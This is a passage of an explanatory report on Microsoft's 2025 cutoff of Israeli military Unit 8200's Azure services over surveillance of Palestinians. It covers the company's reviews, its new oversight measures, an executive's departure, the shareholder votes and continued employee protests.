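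On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". He cited IMOD's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Neither fact proves surveillance, because a defence ministry could have stored satellite images or payroll files there, and the leaked records had already shown that it bought a lot of translation. Emails between engineers might have revealed more about what was stored, but Microsoft has published none.

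Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". Microsoft could confirm from its records where the data was and which tools the customer used, while the Guardian's sources said what the data was. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the failure to examine the military data a major gap in the investigation. Microsoft says it did not do so because of customer privacy. This defence has some force, since few governments or companies would rent storage from a provider that searched their files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But not examining customers' data also means that Microsoft can enforce a ban on mass surveillance only when somebody else discovers the surveillance.

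The archive was on Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres, so neither of the blind spots the company admitted in May explains why the first review missed it. The billing records existed then. Microsoft has not said whether the first reviewers looked at them and saw nothing that called for further questions, or did not look at them.

Microsoft has also not published any finding about the 2021 meeting or about what its executives knew, although emails and internal documents are the natural place to look for evidence of both. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reported that the company had put Smith in charge of the investigation and that Nadella had not commented on it. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, left Covington's findings unchanged.

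### What Microsoft switched off

Smith's message described the decision in narrow terms. Microsoft had told IMOD that it would "cease and disable specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", including "specific cloud storage and AI services and technologies". Smith did not name the affected customer, which he called "a unit within" IMOD. The Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200 and said that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the previous week that the unit had violated the terms of service. Smith did not directly accuse the unit of a breach, but wrote that the company was taking steps to ensure compliance. Microsoft later said that it had given IMOD a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

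Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's work protecting the cybersecurity of Israel and other Middle Eastern countries, including under the Abraham Accords, the agreements that established relations between Israel and several Arab states from 2020. Microsoft also continued to sell IMOD the same kinds of products it had withdrawn from the unit. In its June 2026 summary, the company still listed software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation, among the things it provides to the ministry.

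Microsoft has not published the number or value of the subscriptions it disabled. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the company did not answer when the Associated Press asked how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft could watch for a sudden rise in storage on another account without opening customer content, but it has not said that it does.

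Microsoft was the only large American technology company to have openly cut off services to the Israeli military during the war. Google and Amazon may not have been free to do the same. Leaked documents described by The Wire indicate that the Project Nimbus contract prohibits the two companies from restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service, and imposes heavy financial penalties for doing so. The documents support what people in the industry already believed about the contract.

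### Whether the cutoff had any effect

Unit 8200 had probably moved most of the archive by the time Microsoft acted. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation's publication, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to the newspaper's questions, and no one has publicly confirmed that the data arrived there. If the dates are right, the unit moved the archive before Covington started work. This would have done little harm to Covington's review, which was never going to open the files, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator who wanted to examine them.

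The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, filed a complaint with Ireland's Data Protection Commission in December 2025. It accused Microsoft's Irish business of facilitating the mass processing of illegal surveillance data and included internal company files, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). Al-Quds' *Complaint Against "Microsoft" for Aiding the Occupation by Concealing Evidence* (2025), citing Bloomberg, adds that the group relied on employees' claims that Microsoft had helped remove evidence from European data centres. Microsoft replied that customers control their own data and that the customer in this case had moved it, according to the news summary site Particle News. The employees' claim remains an allegation, but both accounts could be partly true, since a customer can order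 a transfer that the provider's staff help carry out.

Israeli officials dismissed the effect of the cutoff. One told the Associated Press anonymously that it would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF, and others told Israeli media that Unit 8200 had backed up its data beforehand. The officials had an obvious interest in playing down the effect. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also reported that the unit had withdrawn its data in time, but warned that there was no easy alternative and that changing providers could take months.

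A US criminal case has since shown that the unit's preparations were incomplete. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the 7 October attack, and their evidence includes six phone recordings supplied by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026), a Shin Bet representative told the FBI in writing that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication of the recordings, and no ruling has been reported.

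The Israeli security agency's account shows that the cutoff deprived Israeli authorities of something they wanted, but it does not disprove the claim that military operations were unharmed, because the copies still exist. It is also the best on-the-record evidence that intercepted calls from Gaza were on Microsoft's cloud, since it comes from an Israeli agency and contradicts the IDF's August 2025 statement. It concerns only one suspect's calls, so the anonymous sources remain the main evidence for surveillance of a whole population.

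### Reactions and the power to switch off surveillance

Nasr called the cutoff a "significant and unprecedented win" for No Azure for Apartheid but said it was not enough. He said Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" and that the "vast majority" of its contract with the military remained. The facts Microsoft has published support his claim about the narrow scope, but the share of the business that remained is unknown.

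Agnès Callamard, head of Amnesty International (2025), welcomed the decision and called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. In October, Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) made public a letter in which Amnesty and other groups asked Microsoft to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities and end any relationship that contributed to abuses. Human Rights Watch noted that Microsoft had not disclosed whether it had carried out heightened human rights due diligence, the closer search for harm linked to their business that is expected of companies in conflict zones. In Israel, Globes warned that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security, because the IDF listens to them for signs of planned attacks.

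In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, an essay for the website Lawfare, the legal scholar Berger (2025) argues that companies that supply the infrastructure for state surveillance also hold a "kill switch" over it. Berger argues that this power matters because other checks are weak, so a company's refusal to take part may be the only outside restraint left. Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect more intelligence after the failures of 7 October, and courts in many democracies tend to defer to governments on national security.

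Berger is also uneasy about this, because it is unclear who should decide which surveillance is abusive, or why a company that objects to storing intercepted calls on Azure should not also object to an intelligence officer using Word or Windows. If companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them. Berger suggests that companies publish clear policies in advance and that US lawmakers consider whether government should have a say in these decisions.

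The events of August suggest that the ability to cut off service gives a provider less power than the essay implies. Microsoft could end its own part in the surveillance but probably could not stop it, because Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the Guardian's article and the cutoff and apparently needed only a few days to move the archive. A provider that investigates before acting, as fairness to the customer requires, gives the customer time to leave. If the Nimbus terms are as reported, Amazon has agreed not to cut off service at all.

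### What prompted the decision

Smith credited the Guardian's reporting and did not mention the protests. The Guardian wrote that the decision resulted directly from its investigation, but added that Microsoft had made it "amid pressure from employees and investors". In July, 60 investors holding $80 million of shares, a very small stake in Microsoft, had asked the company to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. Nasr stressed to The Verge, in a report reproduced by TechYes, that the cutoff came less than a month after the sit-in in Smith's office.

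The Guardian's article was probably the immediate cause of the cutoff. The second review began before the encampment and the sit-in, and the evidence Smith cited matched the article's claims about storage and AI. But earlier press coverage had not been enough. The Associated Press reported in February that the IDF used Azure to compile intercepted calls, and Microsoft responded in May with a review that found no evidence of wrongdoing. The Guardian's August article was harder to dismiss because it named a location, a volume of data and a meeting with the chief executive, all of which Microsoft could check in its own records.

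Employees may have contributed to the cutoff in two ways, though the order of events doesn't establish either. More than a year of protest had made the contracts a public issue, which made a new allegation harder to ignore. Some of the August evidence also came from inside Microsoft, through leaked documents and sources with knowledge of the company. Nobody has shown that those sources were connected to No Azure for Apartheid, but the information they gave journalists led to a change within two months, which the petition had not achieved.

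## Rule changes, shareholder votes and continued protest after the cutoff

Microsoft closed its second review on 4 June 2026 with a five-page summary. The summary repeated the findings about IMOD's use of Dutch storage and AI services that Smith had given staff the previous September. Microsoft wrote that Covington had since finished its work and that "its factual findings remain the same." Most of the new material concerned the company's own rules. Covington had also suggested improvements to Microsoft's processes, and the company said it would adopt them, along with its own ideas, in five areas.

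### The five measures

Microsoft did not say which failure each measure was meant to fix. The middle column below lists the most likely failure for each, inferred from the history of the Unit 8200 project and the protests.

| Measure | Problem it probably addresses | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger review of national security work before Microsoft signs a contract | Microsoft hosted Unit 8200's data without knowing, by its own account, that it included civilians' calls | "Well underway", but a team was still developing the process |
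| Closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US | Staff in Israel may have known more about the project than they told headquarters | Planned: Microsoft was "taking a closer look" |
| Periodic reviews of its acceptable use and national security policies | The project grew for years, and a war began, before Microsoft looked into it | In progress, with no completion date |
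| More guidance for employees on what customers may do and when to raise a question | Executives at the Israeli subsidiary had reportedly heard that the unit's files were audio | In progress, with no completion date |
| A new channel for concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology | Microsoft had told a protester to take such concerns to a manager or the staff complaints department | Open since 5 November 2025 |

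Only the reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, was fully in force. It is a section of the website where Microsoft employees already reported misconduct. They can use it, anonymously if they wish, to report practices they think break company policy on developing or deploying technology. A dedicated team follows up, and Microsoft's ban on retaliation applies.

Smith announced the channel in an email to all staff. Microsoft sent the same email to shareholders in *Microsoft's Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), because it concerned a human rights proposal they would vote on a month later. The timing suggests that Microsoft had investors in mind as well as employees.

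The channel would suit an engineer who noticed that a customer was storing intercepted calls. It is much less useful to someone who thinks Microsoft should not sell to the Israeli military at all, since a sale can comply with every company policy. An end to such sales is the first demand of No Azure for Apartheid. The summary does not include figures on how many people have used the channel or what resulted from their reports.

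The measure on security clearances is the least developed and may matter most. A clearance lets its holder see a government's secrets, normally on the condition that they not share them with people who lack one. An employee in Israel could therefore know what a military customer was storing and be legally barred from telling Microsoft's lawyers in Redmond. Microsoft promises clearer guidance and says it will obey each country's clearance laws, but it does not say what an employee should do when those laws prevent them from reporting misuse.

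The pre-contract review could have made a difference in 2021, when a signals intelligence unit wanted to move most of its data to Azure. A careful reviewer would have had reason to ask whose communications the data contained. But a customer can give a false answer or later change what it stores. After signing, Microsoft would still depend largely on its business records, employees and journalists to discover misuse.

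### What the summary left out

In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the second review's factual findings. It did so only in a narrow sense, because the findings in the June summary take up a few sentences and add nothing to what Smith had said nine months earlier. The summary still leaves out how many subscriptions Microsoft disabled, which AI services the unit had used, and Nadella's 2021 meeting.

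The summary also makes no finding on whether the military used the stored calls to choose targets. Covington could hardly have determined that from Microsoft's business records. But the summary neither repeats nor withdraws the first review's conclusion that there was no evidence of harm.

Microsoft describes both reviews as "attorney-directed." US law generally lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, and publishing some of them can weaken that protection. This may explain why the summary is short, though Microsoft has not given this reason.

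The summary does not address an allegation about how the archive left Europe. It says that, "according to public reporting," IMOD apparently planned to move the data to a competitor, although Microsoft's own records should show when large amounts of data left its data centres. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has alleged that Microsoft approved requests to raise the amount of data Israel could download in the days after the Guardian's report, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026), an Israeli news report. The group made the allegation six months before the summary.

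### The departure of Microsoft Israel's head

The summary also does not mention the managers who had just left Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. In early May 2026 the company announced that the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, would step down on 31 May after four years. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised the subsidiary's growth under him and did not mention the inquiry. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, neither side gave a reason for his departure beyond "a new professional path" in technology and AI.

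Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Haimovich was leaving because of the investigation. The Guardian described the general manager as vital to the relationship with Unit 8200. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* also tied the departure to an investigation by global management, which feared that the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry had broken the company's code of ethics. The Jerusalem Post reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left and that Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business.

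*Microsoft Israel head to step down amid military surveillance inquiry* (Aaj News, 2026) quotes sources who said the inquiry's findings had prompted the departures. The inquiry had examined whether staff in Israel were fully open with headquarters about the military's use of Azure. Daily Sabah gave a similar account.

Haimovich's departure, its date and Microsoft's praise are documented. The link to the inquiry rests on unnamed sources, but the Guardian and Globes both reported it, and several governance managers left at the same time, which makes a coincidence less likely. Haimovich's career also fits the link. Haimovich joined Microsoft in 2019 to lead its public sector business in Israel, a job that would normally cover the defence ministry, and so probably held that post when the Unit 8200 project began.

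None of this shows that Haimovich misled anyone. The account that the Israeli office withheld information from headquarters also helps headquarters, because it supports Microsoft's claim that its leaders did not know about the surveillance. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its actions, The National (2026) reported. In August, Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam as general manager of Microsoft Israel. He had run the chipmaker Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

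### The shareholder votes

While employees protested, 59 shareholders holding more than $80 million of Microsoft stock asked the company on 1 July 2025 to report publicly on how well its human rights due diligence worked, including whether it could catch customers who used Microsoft's cloud or AI to violate human rights or the laws of war. US shareholders can put such proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The votes are usually advisory, but a large minority can still worry a board. The shareholders' leaflet, *MICROSOFT HAS A DUE DILIGENCE PROBLEM*, pointed out that journalists had exposed surveillance on Azure after an earlier company review.

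Microsoft's board replied that the company already had a "robust" programme in line with United Nations and OECD standards, which outside experts also evaluated, and that a further report was therefore "unnecessary" (The National, 2025). The shareholders had asked whether Microsoft's process worked, but the board answered only that it had one. The contrast between the first review and the cutoff four months later gave shareholders good reason to ask.

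The most prominent outside opponents were the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, and JLens, an affiliated investment adviser. Before the vote, ADL (2025) called the proposal politically motivated and said it would stigmatise lawful business with Israel and expose Microsoft to financial and legal risk. The two groups also linked the proposal to the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement. They were right that Israel's conduct in Gaza was the filers' main example, but the report the filers requested would have covered any customer.

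The shareholders filed the proposal in July, before the sit-in in Smith's office and the Guardian's report on Unit 8200, so neither event can have inspired it. A timeline that ADL (2025) published after the vote dates the filing to 21 October, two months after the sit-in, but that was the day Microsoft published the proposal in its voting papers.

The two main proxy advisers, firms that advise large investors on how to vote, disagreed on the proposal. Glass Lewis recommended voting against it, while Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) recommended voting for it, an endorsement GeekWire called rare for a first-time filing. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also backed the proposal.

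Shareholders rejected the proposal on 5 December 2025. Microsoft counted 1.34 billion shares in favour and 3.74 billion against, or 26.34 per cent support. The filers held a tiny stake, so nearly all the votes in favour came from other investors. A separate proposal on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, such as Saudi Arabia, won 27.48 per cent. None of the other four shareholder proposals won more than 14 per cent. The similar support for the top two proposals suggests that many of these investors were worried about Microsoft's human rights risks in general rather than about Israel in particular.

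The investors refiled their proposal in July 2026, and it reached the ballot for the 8 December annual meeting as Proposal 5. A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, led the filing with 55 other shareholders. Together they held more than $300 million of stock, almost four times the previous year's total, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). No result is available yet.

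The filers said Microsoft's June summary had not answered their request. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* commended the company for publishing the summary but called it "wholly inadequate." The summary covered one unit's use of Azure, set no deadlines and did not address responsibility or remedy for those harmed. The filers also said Microsoft had announced most of the measures before the 2025 vote. Smith's November email had announced the reporting channel and the stronger pre-contract review, and the filers traced others to the voting papers.

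The investors also complained that Microsoft still cannot see how its software is used on customers' own servers, though that was not the problem in the Unit 8200 case. They argued that firing protesters could discourage other employees from reporting harm, which is more relevant to the new channel. Anonymity reduces that risk, though an employee on a small team working on a secret project may be easy to identify.

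In one respect, the new proposal overstates what Microsoft has admitted. The text published by IPJC, a Catholic social justice group, says Microsoft "confirmed" in June that its cloud had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians. The summary describes such storage only as the Guardian's allegation, and Microsoft has never said what the files contained.

The filers no longer base their broader case on Israel alone. They also cite reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025 and that employees filed internal ethics reports about it. Microsoft says it does not believe the agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance.

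Before the 2026 vote, ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting against two "Israel-related" human rights proposals, according to an ADL release carried by Targeted News Service on 5 December. Proposal 5 is almost certainly one of the two, which would mean that ISS had reversed its advice. The June summary may have persuaded ISS that Microsoft had done enough, but that is a guess.

### Outside criticism and protest in 2026

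Amnesty International, Access Now, Fight for the Future, the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote jointly to Microsoft's leaders on 7 May 2026, four weeks before the company published its summary of the findings. The rights groups asked Microsoft to release the findings, suspend business tied to serious abuses and adopt safeguards against further harm. The summary partly met the first request, but Microsoft did not announce any further suspension.

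After Haimovich's departure, EFF praised Microsoft for investigating and suspending services instead of denying everything. It urged Google and Amazon to follow, although their reported contract terms may prevent them from cutting Israel off. It also criticised Microsoft for not saying which services it had suspended, and for leaving the public to "infer the connection" between the departure and the inquiry. EFF wrote that Microsoft had reportedly fired Haimovich, which goes further than the evidence.

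In December 2025 a coalition of legal groups warned Microsoft that there was a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that its Israeli contracts contributed to genocide and war crimes. A second letter followed on the eve of the 2026 annual meeting, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services Likely Contributing Substantially to Israeli* (2026). The groups demanded the full findings, an independent investigation of every Israeli government contract, and an end to any business that might contribute to violations. The letters could matter in a later case, although they are not lawsuits themselves and prove nothing about the contracts. Liability for assisting a crime often depends on what the helper knew, and executives who have received such a warning would find it harder to claim ignorance.

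Protest also continued inside the company. No Azure for Apartheid disrupted the Build developer conference on 2 and 3 June 2026, for the third year in a row, according to The Arab Daily News. On 26 June a technician at a Microsoft data centre in Italy resigned in an email to thousands of colleagues across Europe, calling on them to join a "worker intifada." The technician, whom ynet identifies only as Nour, had spent almost two years keeping the servers cooled and powered. Nour's email also said that Azure hosted Al-Munaseq, an app that Palestinians need to request Israeli travel permits. The investors make a similar claim about the app, which the June summary does not mention.

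In August, a year after the encampment in Redmond, Nasr told KIRO 7 (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026) that the cutoff was "validation that direct action works, that escalation works." The Guardian's investigation was probably a more immediate cause of the cutoff than the protests. Nasr and the other organisers still want Microsoft to end all its business with the Israeli military.
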